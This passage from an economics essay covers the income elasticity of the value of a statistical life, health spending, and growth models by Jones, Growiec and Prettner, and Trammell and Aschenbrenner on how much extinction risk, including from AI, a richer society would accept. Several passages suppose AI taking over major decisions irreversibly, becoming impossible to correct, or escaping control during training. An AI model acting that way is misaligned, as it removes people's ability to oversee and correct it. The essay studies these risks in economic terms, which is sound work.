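| Hammitt and colleagues, corrected | Wages in Taiwan | 0.65 to 0.91 | 0.45 to 0.71 | 4- to 8-fold |
| OECD, recommended value | Wages and surveys | 1 | 0.8 | 10-fold |
| Kniesner and colleagues, average | Wages of the same US workers over time | 1.4 | 1.2 | 25-fold |
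| Costa and Kahn | US wages, 1940–1980 | 1.5 to 1.7 | 1.3 to 1.5 | 32- to 50-fold |

The second term in the formula is always positive, so the elasticity must be larger than γ. But Hammitt and colleagues, citing a 2018 review, report that the lowest estimates of γ from people's attitudes to financial risk are around 1 and that many are above 5. If γ is at least 1, the elasticity can't be 0.55. The economist Louis Kaplow drew attention to this puzzle in 2005.

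One solution is to accept a lower γ. Chetty (2006), in *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion*, inferred γ from how much people work. People don't cut their hours sharply when their wages rise, as they would if extra money quickly lost its value. Across 33 studies of working hours, Chetty found an average γ of about 0.7, assuming that people enjoy goods equally whether they work a lot or a little. At a ratio of 5, this implies an elasticity of about 0.9, which fits most of the VSL evidence. It also implies that safety is not a luxury, because the ratio would slowly fall as people got richer. But Chetty's estimates range up to nearly 2, so they don't rule out the higher values that would make safety a luxury.

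Kniesner and colleagues resolve the puzzle in the opposite way, arguing that earlier studies underestimated the elasticity and that their own results agree with the usual estimates of risk aversion. A third possibility is that the link between γ and the VSL is weaker than the formula implies. Hammitt and colleagues cite work by Mary Evans and Kerry Smith showing that the elasticity need not exceed γ if people can adjust how much they work. Trammell argues that new products could also break the link.

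Several studies find an elasticity of about 1 or more among the poor and about 0.5 among the rich, and no constant γ can produce that pattern. If γ is above 1, the elasticity falls as people get richer but never drops below γ. If γ is below 1, the elasticity moves toward 1 as consumption grows. Either γ is lower at higher incomes, perhaps because rich people have more things to spend money on, or the studies underestimate how much rich people value safety. If γ does fall with income, past increases in the value of life would be a poor guide to what happens in a country ten times richer than the United States.

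### Health spending

Health care is another test, since most people buy it partly to live longer. Hall and Jones's model implied that the best share for the United States to spend on health would exceed 30% by 2050. According to the official accounts, health care took about 13% of US GDP in 2000, 17% in 2010 and 18% in 2024. (Hall and Jones's own shares are somewhat higher because they leave investment out of the total.) Most of the increase came in the first ten years, although incomes kept growing afterwards. Health care has not taken the steadily growing share that was best in the main runs of their model, though Hall and Jones were not forecasting actual spending.

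A rise in the share of income spent on health doesn't prove that rising income caused it, because insurance, an ageing population and new treatments also raise spending. *Income and Health Spending* (Acemoglu, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2013) isolates the effect of income by using income changes that had nothing to do with health. When the world price of oil rose in the 1970s, parts of the American South with large oil reserves gained income relative to parts without them, and when the price fell they lost ground. The paper compares health spending across these areas from 1970 to 1990. It estimates an income elasticity of 0.7, with a confidence interval that reaches 1.1, and concludes that rising income was unlikely to be a major cause of the growing health share.

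This is some of the best evidence against the luxury argument, because the price of oil is a much cleaner source of variation in income than the differences between richer and poorer patients. But it has an important gap, because comparing areas within a country cannot detect effects that higher income has on the whole country at once. For example, a richer country may fund more medical research, and the resulting treatments raise spending in areas with and without oil. Countries make most decisions about catastrophe prevention at the national level, so these effects could matter more for preventing pandemics or nuclear war than for doctor visits.

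### Willingness to pay and the share of the budget

The VSL measures willingness to pay for a small, fixed amount of extra safety, but whether safety is a luxury depends on how spending on it changes with income when people can choose the amount. Hammitt and colleagues note this difference and cite Flores and Carson (1997), who showed that the income elasticities of willingness to pay and of demand can differ widely. A good can be a luxury even if willingness to pay for a fixed amount of it rises more slowly than income.

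In the simplest case, with one good and constant elasticities, the relationship is:

income elasticity of demand = price elasticity × income elasticity of willingness to pay

The price elasticity here is the percentage by which people buy more when the price falls by 1%. If it is 2 and the elasticity of willingness to pay is 0.7, the income elasticity of demand is 1.4, and the good is a luxury. If the price elasticity is instead 0.5, the income elasticity of demand is 0.35, and the good is a necessity.

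Whether spending on catastrophe prevention grows faster than income depends on which projects are available. Suppose a country with a VSL of $10 million funds every project that costs less than $10 million per expected death prevented, for a total of $1 billion a year. If its income doubles and the income elasticity of its VSL is 0.7, its VSL rises to about $16 million, and projects that cost between $10 million and $16 million per expected death prevented become worth funding. If those projects cost another $1.5 billion a year in total, spending rises to $2.5 billion, a larger share of income than before. If they cost only $300 million, spending rises to $1.3 billion and its share of income falls by about a third.

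The VSL evidence alone does not show that safety is a luxury good in countries that are already rich. An income elasticity somewhat below 1 fits most of the comparisons between people, as well as the corrected Taiwanese data and the oil study. The evidence for a higher elasticity comes mainly from Costa and Kahn's five census years and Kniesner and colleagues' panel of workers. Both are serious evidence, but more of the studies support the lower figure. Safety looks more like a luxury good in poor countries that are becoming middle-income ones. Nobody has data for a society ten times richer than today's richest, and the OECD warns that its estimates are especially uncertain at very high incomes.

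An elasticity below 1 also creates a problem for prevention that depends on skilled staff. Suppose an inspection programme prevents deaths at a cost of $9 million each, almost all of it wages. If incomes and wages double, the cost rises to $18 million per death, while the VSL rises to only $16 million. The country can afford the programme more easily, but by its own valuation the programme is no longer worth the money. This would change if the country found a way to do the same inspections with fewer people.

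## Models in which rich societies slow risky technology

If people will give up a growing share of their income for safety, a rich enough society might also give up some economic growth. Jones built several models to find out when it should. The models identify what would be best for people given their preferences, not whether markets or governments would choose it.

### Choosing how fast to grow

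In a 2011 version of *Life and Growth*, Jones compares economic growth to driving, which can be slow and safe or fast and reckless. Each generation lives for two periods. It consumes c₀ when young and chooses a growth rate g, so that survivors consume c₀(1 + g) when old. Faster growth means introducing more new ideas with less regard for safety, so fewer people survive. The chance of surviving is e^(−δg), where δ measures how dangerous growth is. Expected lifetime utility is:

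U = u(c₀) + e^(−δg) · u(c), where c = c₀(1 + g)

At the best growth rate, a little more growth would add as much utility through consumption as it would remove through deaths:

u′(c) · c₀ = δ · u(c)

Rearranging this brings back the value-of-life ratio:

(1 + g) × value-of-life ratio = 1/δ

The right-hand side never changes. If the ratio rises as people get richer, growth has to fall.

When γ is below 1, the ratio does not keep rising, so growth continues. In Jones's example, γ is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and the ratio stays at 2. Consumption grows fivefold every generation, forever. Under the survival formula, a third of each generation dies early, but people still prefer this to slower growth.

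The next table solves the same model for a γ of 2, with a ratio that starts at 5 when consumption is 1.

| Generation | Consumption when young | Growth it chooses | Chance of dying early |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 38% | 3.7% |
| Second | 1.38 | 16% | 1.6% |
| Third | 1.60 | 7% | 0.7% |
| Fourth | 1.72 | 3% | 0.3% |
| Eventually | 1.83 | 0% | 0% |

Growth ends when the ratio reaches 10, because even the smallest risk then does more expected harm than the growth is worth. This happens before consumption has doubled if γ is 2, but with logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the ratio rises so slowly that consumption first increases 148-fold.

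The death rate in this model can represent either separate deaths or a single catastrophe that kills everyone. Under the second reading, a society with a γ below 1 keeps growing until the catastrophe inevitably happens. A society with a γ of 1 or more eventually stops taking the risk and survives indefinitely if the catastrophe hasn't happened by then.

The complete halt depends on assuming that each extra bit of growth is equally dangerous. If the danger instead rises more than in proportion to growth, slow growth is almost safe, and Jones finds that growth keeps slowing but never reaches zero.

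In a 2013 version of the paper, Jones replaced the choice of a growth rate with a simpler choice between doing research and stopping, which he calls Russian roulette. Research usually raises a generation's consumption by a fixed percentage, but it occasionally kills everyone in that generation. If research offers 10% more consumption and a 1% chance of death, it is worthwhile as long as the ratio is below about 10. A society whose ratio keeps rising therefore eventually stops doing research, as before. Each generation cares only about itself, so the result does not depend on concern for the distant future.

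### Redirecting research instead of stopping it

Research also makes people safer, and Jones's main model allows for this. Scientists can look for ideas that raise consumption or ideas that save lives, such as drugs, airbags and pollution scrubbers. Workers then produce both kinds of goods. The best division of workers follows a rule much like the one for health spending:

workers making life-saving goods / workers making consumption goods = β × death rate × value of a life relative to consumption

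Here β is the percentage by which the death rate falls when people have 1% more life-saving goods. As the economy grows, the death rate falls, which leaves fewer lives to save. But each life becomes more valuable relative to consumption if γ is above 1. If γ is greater than 1 + β, the value of each life rises faster than the number of lives left to save falls, and almost all scientists and workers eventually move into saving lives. If γ is less than 1 + β, they move away from saving lives.

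This leaves a range, between 1 and 1 + β, in which life keeps becoming more valuable relative to consumption but a shrinking share of the economy goes to protecting it. The luxury argument can therefore fail even if its first premise is true, because safety spending works well and leaves little danger to remove.

Jones estimates β from US trends between 1960 and 2007. Age-adjusted death rates fell by 1.2% a year while real health spending rose by 4.1% a year, which makes β about 0.29 if spending caused the whole decline. With that β, the rising value of life shifts resources toward safety in the model if γ is above roughly 1.3. Of the main VSL estimates in the previous section, only Costa and Kahn's implies a γ that high. Research on asset prices gives more support for a γ above this threshold.

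When the value of life outweighs the value of more consumption, consumption grows more slowly than it could, but it never stops growing. Jones gives the example of growth falling from 4% a year to 1%, though his calibrations mostly show a smaller slowdown. Across them, consumption grows at between 33% and 79% of the feasible rate, with an average of 56%, so a feasible 4% becomes between 1.3% and 3.2%. Growth continues in this model because deaths depend on how good life-saving technology is, whereas in the simpler models they depend on growth itself.

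In the model, GDP does not slow in the long run, because life-saving goods also count toward GDP. The society would invent as much as ever, but mostly medicines and safety equipment. The model also contains no dangerous inventions. New consumer goods take scientists away from medicine, but they don't kill anyone. The model is therefore a better guide to how a rich society would divide its research budget than to whether it would hold back a technology that threatens it.

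### Has research shifted toward saving lives?

The model predicts that research should move toward saving lives if γ is high enough, and Jones found several signs of this.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Health share of US research spending | about 7% (1960) | about 25% (2007) |
| Health share of research spending in eight rich countries | about 9% (1991) | 16% (2006) |
| Share of US patents for drugs and medical equipment | about 4% (1963) | over 13% (1999) |

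Jones pieced together the American spending figures from several surveys and calls them imperfect, but all the series rise. Between 1950 and 2009, Americans' real consumption of health care per person grew by 4.67% a year, while their consumption of everything else grew by 1.84%, assuming prices in the two sectors rose equally fast.

These trends fit the theory but have other possible explanations. Companies may do more medical research because insurance and ageing have enlarged the market for treatments. Health research is also a poor measure of safety research, since it includes cosmetic surgery and leaves out safer roads. Companies can sell drugs to patients, but preventing nuclear war is a public good, so a growing share of research on medicine is weak evidence that rich societies restrain dangerous technologies.

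### Fast growth against a chance of extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applied the same reasoning to a technology that might greatly enrich people or kill them all. In the first of two models, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year for as long as society leaves it running, but each year brings a small chance of extinction. Society decides how long to run it. The best time to stop is when:

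value-of-life ratio = growth rate / yearly chance of extinction

Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth around $250,000, about 6 times yearly consumption per person, which is around $40,000. In the model, if the chance of extinction is 1% a year, society should run the AI until a year of life is worth 10 times yearly consumption per person.

| Curvature | Years of running the AI | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
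|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% |

In Jones's model, with logarithmic utility and a 1% yearly risk, it is best to accept a one-in-three chance of ending humanity. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should stop using the AI once the ratio reaches 5. The ratio is already 6, so society should never switch the AI on, whichever γ in the table applies. Jones chose both risk figures for illustration, and nobody can measure the actual risk precisely enough to distinguish 1% from 2%.

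The second model avoids this problem by calculating how large a risk would be acceptable. Society either adopts AI permanently or never adopts it. Consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and faster with it, but adopting AI carries a one-time risk, at the start, that everyone dies. The table gives the largest acceptable value of that risk. In the last two columns, AI also cuts the ordinary death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

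| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

Jones changed this model in April 2024, according to his list of publications, *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*. In a later talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) gives a limit on acceptable existential risk of "2% or less" for a γ of 2 or 3 when AI brings only faster growth. He also cites a survey of experts whose median estimate of the risk was 5%. At that level, a society with logarithmic utility should go ahead with AI, but a society with a γ of 2 should do so only if AI also prolongs life.

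Infinite consumption hardly changes the answer when γ is 2 because utility has a ceiling. In this calibration the ceiling is 7 and Americans are already at 6, so unlimited wealth would improve each year of life by only a sixth. Ordinary growth of 2% would also bring people closer to the ceiling, and at the discount rate Jones uses, it would deliver half the benefit of infinite consumption. AI can add only the other half, which a 7.1% chance of losing everything would cancel out.

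### The same wealth effect can favour taking the risk

The prospect of longer lives raises the risk people will accept much more than extra consumption does. The value of added years doesn't level off in this model, since a second century of life is worth about as much as the first. Dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are equally bad for the person who dies, so people will accept more of one risk to reduce the other. In his 2025 talk, Jones reports that even with a γ of 3, society would accept about a 25% risk of catastrophe to halve death rates, and that this holds even if it gives future generations as much weight as the present one.

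Technologies that could save lives complicate the luxury argument. A rich society cares more about survival and less about consumption, so it is wary of an AI that only produces more goods. But it also cares more about curing disease, and would spend money or accept risk to get cures. Whether greater wealth leads to caution therefore depends on what people expect from the technology. Wealth clearly favours caution about a weapon or a new industrial chemical, but its effect is ambiguous for AI and some kinds of biotechnology.

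Jones's calculation may overstate how much risk is acceptable. It treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. As he notes, many people think the chance of extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk. The calculation also assumes that nobody can get the cures without the danger. In his talk, Jones suggests that concentrating on narrow AI, such as AI for medical research, might reduce the risk.

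### A much stricter answer

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They argue that growth of 20% to 30% a year would require AI to take over the major decisions too, because human managers and politicians would otherwise slow growth. They expect such a takeover to be irreversible, and to lead to human extinction if the AI's goals conflict with human welfare.

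They agree with Jones that curvature decides the matter, but their limits for a γ above 1 are far lower. With AI-driven growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, the largest acceptable chance of immediate extinction is 45% with logarithmic utility, about 0.28% with a γ of 1.5, and about 0.001% with a γ of 2. (Their text gives the middle figure as 0.0028%, but their table shows a probability of 0.0028.)

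Most of this difference comes from the different values they place on life. Jones chooses ū to match the VSL, while Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at bare subsistence consumption. Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. A year of life is then worth about 430 years' consumption if γ is 1.5 and about 47,000 if γ is 2, whereas the VSL implies about 6. With a ratio of 6 and everything else unchanged, the acceptable chance of extinction would be about 16% for a γ of 1.5 and 8% for a γ of 2.

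So these very low limits are weak evidence that a society with ordinary preferences would reject AI. The comparison does show that the result depends heavily on the starting value of life, as well as on how fast that value rises, because a society that already values life very highly is cautious before it gets any richer.

Growiec and Prettner also consider extinction that is certain but comes later, for example because an AI that was safe at first turns out to be impossible to correct. With the same growth and discount rates, society should accept this if extinction is at least 42 years away with logarithmic utility, or at least 196 years away with a γ of 1.5. These periods are so short because a 3% discount rate gives little weight to people living after they end. At a discount rate of 1%, the minimums rise to 85 and 613 years.

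### What waiting costs

In practice, a society can delay a technology rather than adopt it now or reject it forever, and use the time to learn how dangerous it is or to make it safer. Jones leaves this option out of his calculations, but he cites *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, a 2023 paper by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, which shows that delay can be the best policy for technologies with large benefits and large harms if the harms are partly irreversible. A society that waits can still adopt the technology later, but it may be unable to undo the damage from adopting too early, and it could not undo extinction.

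Wealth changes how much a society loses by waiting. The next table shows how much a delay has to reduce the chance of extinction to be worthwhile, if that chance is small to begin with. The figures come from Jones's second model, without longer lives, and assume that society can put off 10% growth for five years while consumption keeps growing at 2%.

| Curvature | At today's US consumption | At ten times that consumption |
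|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (logarithmic) | 3.8 percentage points | 3.1 percentage points |
| γ = 2 | 1 percentage point | 0.1 percentage points |

With a γ of 2, a society ten times richer would accept a five-year delay for a tenth of the safety improvement needed to justify it today. It gives up very little by waiting, because its people already have nearly all the well-being that consumption can provide. With logarithmic utility, the tenfold rise in wealth makes hardly any difference. The case for a temporary delay is probably the theory's clearest support for slowing down, since a delay requires neither giving up the technology for good nor knowing exactly how dangerous it is. But the delay has to improve safety, and it would only postpone the danger if nobody studied it during those five years.

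### When the dangerous technology is the source of the wealth

Jones's older models treat all growth as alike, but for AI the source of the wealth matters a great deal. With a γ of 2, the largest chance of extinction that society should accept for 10% growth is 4.9% at today's consumption but only about 0.5% at ten times that level. Becoming that rich takes about 115 years at ordinary growth of 2% a year and 23 years at the 10% that AI would bring. But with AI, society has by then already taken a risk that it would have refused if it had been that rich at the start.

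The wealth effect cannot protect a society from the technology that makes it rich if the danger comes before the wealth. In Jones's second model, people decide whether to adopt AI at today's level of consumption, and all the risk comes at the moment they adopt it. The survivors' new wealth will make them more careful about nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and later inventions, but it comes too late to make them more careful about AI.

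The prospects are better if useful systems arrive before dangerous ones. Suppose safe AI raises consumption by 10% a year for five years, and companies then develop a system that might kill everyone. By then consumption has risen by 65%, and with a γ of 2 the acceptable risk has dropped from 4.9% to about 3%. This is a modest gain in caution, and it depends on AI bringing large economic benefits well before it becomes dangerous.

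For wealth to slow risky technology, society must also be able to stop using it. In Jones's first model, society runs the AI for four and a half years, then turns it off because people have become rich enough to care more about the danger than about further growth. If AI takes over permanently, as Growiec and Prettner expect, people might still become richer and want more safety, but they would have no way to get it.

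In Jones's first model, consumption stays constant forever once the AI is off, which makes running the AI look better than it would in an economy that was growing anyway. With a γ of 2 and a yearly extinction risk of 1%, the society in the model accepts a 4% chance of extinction to raise its consumption by 57%. Ordinary growth would raise consumption by the same amount in about 23 years without any risk from AI.

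### Whose wealth, and whose caution

These models assume that everyone has the same income and preferences, but people differ in both. SIEPR's *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* reports that Jones thinks poorer countries may be more willing than the United States to risk AI, because extra income is worth more to them.

His first model shows how much countries could disagree. Suppose γ is 2 and AI brings 10% growth and a 2% yearly chance of extinction. The United States, with a ratio of 6, should never switch it on. A country with half the consumption per person has a ratio of only 2.5, so it should run the AI for more than five years and accept a total extinction risk of 10%. But the catastrophe would kill Americans too. Their greater wealth would make them want to stop the AI, but it would protect them only if they could persuade or pay the other country to stop.

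Greater wariness of AI in rich countries would fit this prediction without confirming it. People there might fear for well-paid jobs or have less trust in AI companies. People in poorer countries might expect more from AI, for example because they have fewer doctors and teachers. A delay by an AI company would not show that wealth was the cause either, since a company may postpone a new system because its security is weak or because it has learned something worrying about the last one. Better evidence would be a country whose people grew more cautious as their incomes rose, while their beliefs about the danger stayed the same.

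The people who make decisions about AI may also tolerate more risk than everyone else. Jones points out that this may be true of AI entrepreneurs. Growiec and Prettner say the same of political leaders and the heads of AI companies, and add that competition may push them to take risks they would rather avoid. They note that the heads of several AI companies have said in interviews that the chance of catastrophe is roughly 10% to 25%. The luxury argument implies that these executives should be more cautious than the citizens they would be putting at risk, because they are far richer, but differences in γ can easily outweigh differences in wealth. At a yearly extinction risk of 1%, an executive with logarithmic utility and an average American's consumption would want to run the AI for 40 years, while fellow citizens with a γ of 2 would want to stop it after four and a half years.

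## Models in which catastrophic risk rises and then falls with wealth

Jones's models show how much extinction risk a society should accept at a given level of wealth, but not how that risk would change over centuries of growth. Trammell and Aschenbrenner modeled this change. In their model, the hazard rate, which is the yearly chance of human extinction or an equally complete loss, can rise with wealth and then fall. This pattern is called an existential risk Kuznets curve. At first people are too poor to give up consumption for safety, and later they are rich enough to give up a great deal. The curve is named after the economist Simon Kuznets, who proposed in 1955 that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop. Its logic resembles that of Nancy Stokey's 1998 pollution model.

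Aschenbrenner wrote the first version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper alone in 2019. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains, inventors in that version's model choose between ordinary technology and safety technology, and a larger economy raises the annual risk of catastrophe. Aschenbrenner found that the risk rises and then falls under moderate assumptions, but that a catastrophe may be unavoidable if the danger grows quickly with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish rapidly. The simpler December 2024 version drops the inventors. Technology grows at a fixed rate, and a planner decides how much consumption to give up for safety.

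### Survival requires the danger to keep falling

If the hazard rate stays at 0.1% a year forever, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and almost no chance of surviving 10,000. If the rate instead starts at 0.1% and halves every century, cumulative risk (the hazard rate summed over time) never exceeds about 0.14, and the chance of surviving indefinitely is 87%. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls toward zero fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite.

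Trammell and Aschenbrenner first consider a world without any safety policy, where each level of technology has its own hazard rate. Each level adds to cumulative risk its hazard rate multiplied by the time society spends there. A level with a hazard rate of 0.2% a year adds 0.1 if it lasts 50 years and 0.05 if it lasts 25. If later technology is safe enough for cumulative risk to be finite, faster progress raises the chance of survival because society passes through every dangerous level more quickly. Otherwise, a catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed of progress.

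Going backwards would not help either. A world that returned to 1924 might at first face a much lower hazard than today's, but it would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and biotechnological dangers of the following century again.

This argument gives no reason to expect advanced technology to be safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a planner who can pay for safety.

### Giving up consumption for safety

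The model has two main equations:

C = A·x

hazard rate = δ̄·A^α·x^β

A is the level of technology, measured by the most that people could consume with it. C is what they actually consume, and x is the share of possible consumption that they keep. Society uses its technology without restraint when x is 1 and gives up 10% of possible consumption when x is 0.9, for example by banning a dangerous production method.

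| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| g | Yearly growth of technology | 2% |
| δ̄ | Overall level of danger | 0.00012 |
| α | Percentage rise in the hazard when technology advances by 1% and x stays the same | 1 |
| β | Percentage fall in the hazard when x falls by 1% | 2 |
| γ | Curvature of utility | 1.5 |
| ρ | Yearly discount rate | 2% |

The authors assume that α is above zero, which means new technology makes the world more dangerous unless policy responds. They deliberately concede this to people who think progress has raised the risk of extinction.

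They assume β is above 1 so that safety efforts have diminishing returns. When β is 2, giving up the first 10% of consumption lowers the hazard by 19%, and giving up the next 10% lowers it by another 17% of its original level.

Survival also requires β to exceed α. Suppose technology doubles and people keep consuming the same amount, so x halves. With an α of 1 and a β of 2, the better technology doubles the hazard while the lower x cuts it to a quarter, so the hazard halves overall. If α and β were equal, the hazard would not change. Society could then lower it only by consuming less and less until it had nothing left, which the authors regard as another way of destroying civilisation.

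At low levels of technology, the planner gives up no consumption to reduce risk. In the simulation, the hazard today is 0.11% a year, and giving up 1% of consumption for a year would lower the chance of extinction by about 0.002 percentage points. With the simulation's parameters, including the 2% discount rate, the planner values humanity's future at about 210 years of current consumption. The lower risk is therefore worth about 0.45% of a year's consumption, less than half of the 1% given up.

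Twenty-five years later, the hazard has risen to 0.18% and the future is worth about 280 years of consumption. Giving up 1% of consumption now brings an equal benefit, so the planner starts to act. The hazard has risen by two thirds and the value of the future relative to consumption by a third, so the planner acts more because of the greater danger than because of the greater wealth.

The abrupt start is unrealistic, since real societies take some precautions while the danger is still rising. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that a slightly different hazard equation would make the first precautions extremely effective, so the planner would take some from the beginning. That change would not affect the hazard's long-run behavior.

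### Why survival depends on curvature

Once the planner has started to give up consumption, the best policy satisfies this condition:

utility from 1% more consumption = β × hazard rate × value of the future × 1%

If γ is above 1, the left-hand side shrinks as people get richer. Utility then has an upper limit, so the value of the future approaches a limit too, and the hazard has to fall. With a γ of 1.5, a fourfold rise in consumption eventually halves the hazard.

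If γ is below 1, the utility from 1% more consumption keeps growing as people get richer. The value of the future grows at the same pace, so the two stay in balance even if the hazard doesn't fall.

The next table applies the authors' long-run formulas to different values of γ, with the other parameters as in the simulation.

| Curvature | Long-run growth of consumption | Long-run hazard rate | Can humanity survive indefinitely? |
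|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.8 | 1% a year | Settles at 0.2% a year | No |
| γ = 1 (logarithmic) | 1% a year | Falls in proportion to 1/time | No |
| γ = 1.5 | 0.8% a year | Falls by 0.4% a year | Yes |
| γ = 2 | 0.67% a year | Falls by 0.67% a year | Yes |

Logarithmic utility narrowly fails to give humanity a chance of surviving indefinitely, because the hazard falls toward zero too slowly to keep the cumulative hazard finite. With these parameters, humanity has about a 50% chance of surviving from year 1,000 to year 2,000, the same chance of surviving from year 2,000 to year 4,000, and so on for each doubling.

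Consumption grows in every row, but more slowly than technology. The share of possible consumption that society gives up for safety rises toward 100% in every row, including the one where γ is below 1. In the earlier models, a γ below 1 meant that safety was not a luxury. Here society still spends a growing share of its resources on safety, because technology keeps making the world more dangerous. A rising safety budget could therefore reflect rising danger more than a wealth effect.

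### The simulation

Trammell and Aschenbrenner start their simulation in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and treat its 75th year as the present. They take growth, curvature and the discount rate from the middle of the ranges used in macroeconomic research. They value a year of life at four times a year's consumption today, somewhat less than Jones's figure of 6 for the United States, because the planner also represents poorer countries that have dangerous technology. They choose δ̄, α and β partly to match the hazard of about 0.1% a year that Nicholas Stern used in his 2007 review of climate change, and partly to make the curve easy to see.

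With these parameters, humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving from today onwards. The table shows the model's solutions at four points on the path.

| Technology (today = 1) | Years from today | Share of possible consumption given up | Consumption (today = 1) | Yearly hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 1 | 0.11% |
| 1.7 | 25 | 0% | 1.7 | 0.18% |
| 10 | 115 | 67% | 3.3 | 0.11% |
| 100 | 230 | 92% | 7.9 | 0.07% |

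In this simulation, a society with ten times today's technology gives up two thirds of its potential consumption for safety, yet its yearly risk of extinction is about the same as today's. Without that sacrifice, the risk would be 1.1% a year. Wealth therefore leads the society to sacrifice much more for safety, but most of the sacrifice offsets the dangers of better technology.

The hazard also falls much more slowly than it rises. Less than a tenth of the cumulative risk comes in the 25 years before the peak, and over a third comes more than 230 years from now. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the first draft, asked why the graphs cover hundreds of years when people who worry about AI usually think about the next 20 to 100. The growth rate sets this timescale. If technology grew by 10% a year, it would pass through the same levels five times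 as fast.

The simulation shows that the curve is possible, but it is not a forecast. The 65% depends on α and β, which nobody has measured for the world's dangerous technologies.

### Why faster growth lowers state risk

State risk comes from having a technology, such as a stockpile of nuclear weapons that someone could use in any year. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, all risk is state risk, and faster growth always improves the chance of survival if γ is above 1.

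They give the example of a sudden leap that advances technology by ten years. The world skips a decade in which the hazard would have averaged a little over 0.1% a year, so cumulative risk falls by about 0.011 and the chance of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points. People alive at the time might think the leap was a mistake because the yearly hazard would immediately rise by 22%, but the world would have reached that hazard ten years later anyway.

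A lasting change in growth matters far more. If technology grew by 10% a year instead of 2% from now on, society would spend a fifth as long at each level of technology. Cumulative risk would fall to a fifth of its original value or less, and the chance of survival would rise from 65% to at least 92%. This assumes that policy adjusts immediately, however fast technology changes.

Faster growth also makes the planner more careful before any of the new wealth arrives, because people have a more valuable future to lose. With growth of 10%, the planner starts to give up consumption when technology is about 52% above today's level, instead of 66%. The hazard is about a tenth lower at the technology level where it would otherwise have peaked. The effect is modest because utility has a ceiling. With a γ of 1.5 and a 2% discount rate, the future can never be worth more than about 1.4 times what it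 is worth today.

More concern for the future would affect safety policy in much the same way as more wealth. Halving the discount rate would roughly double the value of the future in the long run, and in the model this changes policy about as much as doubling technology. Philosophers who argue for giving future people more weight and economists who want faster growth may therefore be recommending different ways to reach the same safety policy.

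In *The Risks of Stagnation*, published in Works in Progress, Aschenbrenner argued that a world that stopped growing now would be stuck with its present dangers until one of them destroyed it. If growth continues but slows over time, the simulation's parameters allow survival only if technology rises more than 32-fold each time the elapsed time doubles. If technology improved by the same absolute amount every year, people would keep getting richer, but the hazard would fall too slowly for them to survive.

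### Why the effect on transition risk is ambiguous

Transition risk comes from developing a technology. A laboratory might accidentally release a new pathogen, or a company might lose control of an AI system during training. If all risk were of this kind, a world that stopped developing new technology would be perfectly safe.

Slowing technological development may not by itself reduce cumulative risk, because the world still runs every dangerous experiment eventually. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use ζ (zeta) for the percentage by which the hazard rises when technology develops 1% faster. If ζ is 1, doubling the pace of development doubles the yearly hazard but halves the years of exposure, so cumulative risk stays the same. ζ is implicitly 1 in Jones's models of research and AI. If ζ is 2, doubling the pace quadruples the yearly hazard, and cumulative risk doubles. If ζ is below 1, faster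 development lowers cumulative risk.

Safety policy can change these results. When development speeds up and the hazard rises, the planner gives up more consumption for safety. Once precautions have begun, a brief acceleration then lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which equals 5 in the simulation. This result depends on safety measures that protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring sewage for new diseases works equally well whether one laboratory or ten are doing risky research, so doing all the research in the same year is cheaper. Protective equipment does not offer this saving because every laboratory needs its own. The authors stress that their analysis of transition risk is limited and that other plausible models might give different answers.

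The December 2025 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper puts more emphasis on the combination of state and transition risk. The 2024 abstract argued that acceleration usually lowers the risk of a catastrophe, whereas the 2025 abstract describes the growth rate that minimises risk as typically positive and possibly high. Faster growth increases both consumption and safety up to that rate, beyond which society has to choose between them. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter commentary, the safest rate can be finite if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the pace of experimentation, but it is above zero whenever any state risk exists.

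Suppose existing technology creates a hazard of 0.1% a year, and developing new technology adds 0.01% a year when growth is 2%. This added hazard rises with the square of the growth rate. The table leaves out any policy response.

| Growth rate | Years for technology to double | State risk per doubling | Transition risk per doubling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 6.9% | 0.2% | 7.1% |
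| 2% | 35 | 3.5% | 0.3% | 3.8% |
| 6.3% | 11 | 1.1% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| 20% | 3.5 | 0.3% | 3.5% | 3.8% |
| 40% | 1.7 | 0.2% | 6.9% | 7.1% |

The safest growth rate in this example is 6.3%, and growth of 20% is exactly as dangerous as growth of 2%. If developing new technology were ten times as dangerous, the safest rate would be 2%. The theory gives a good reason to prefer some growth to none, but it doesn't show whether the very fast growth that AI might bring is above or below the safest rate.

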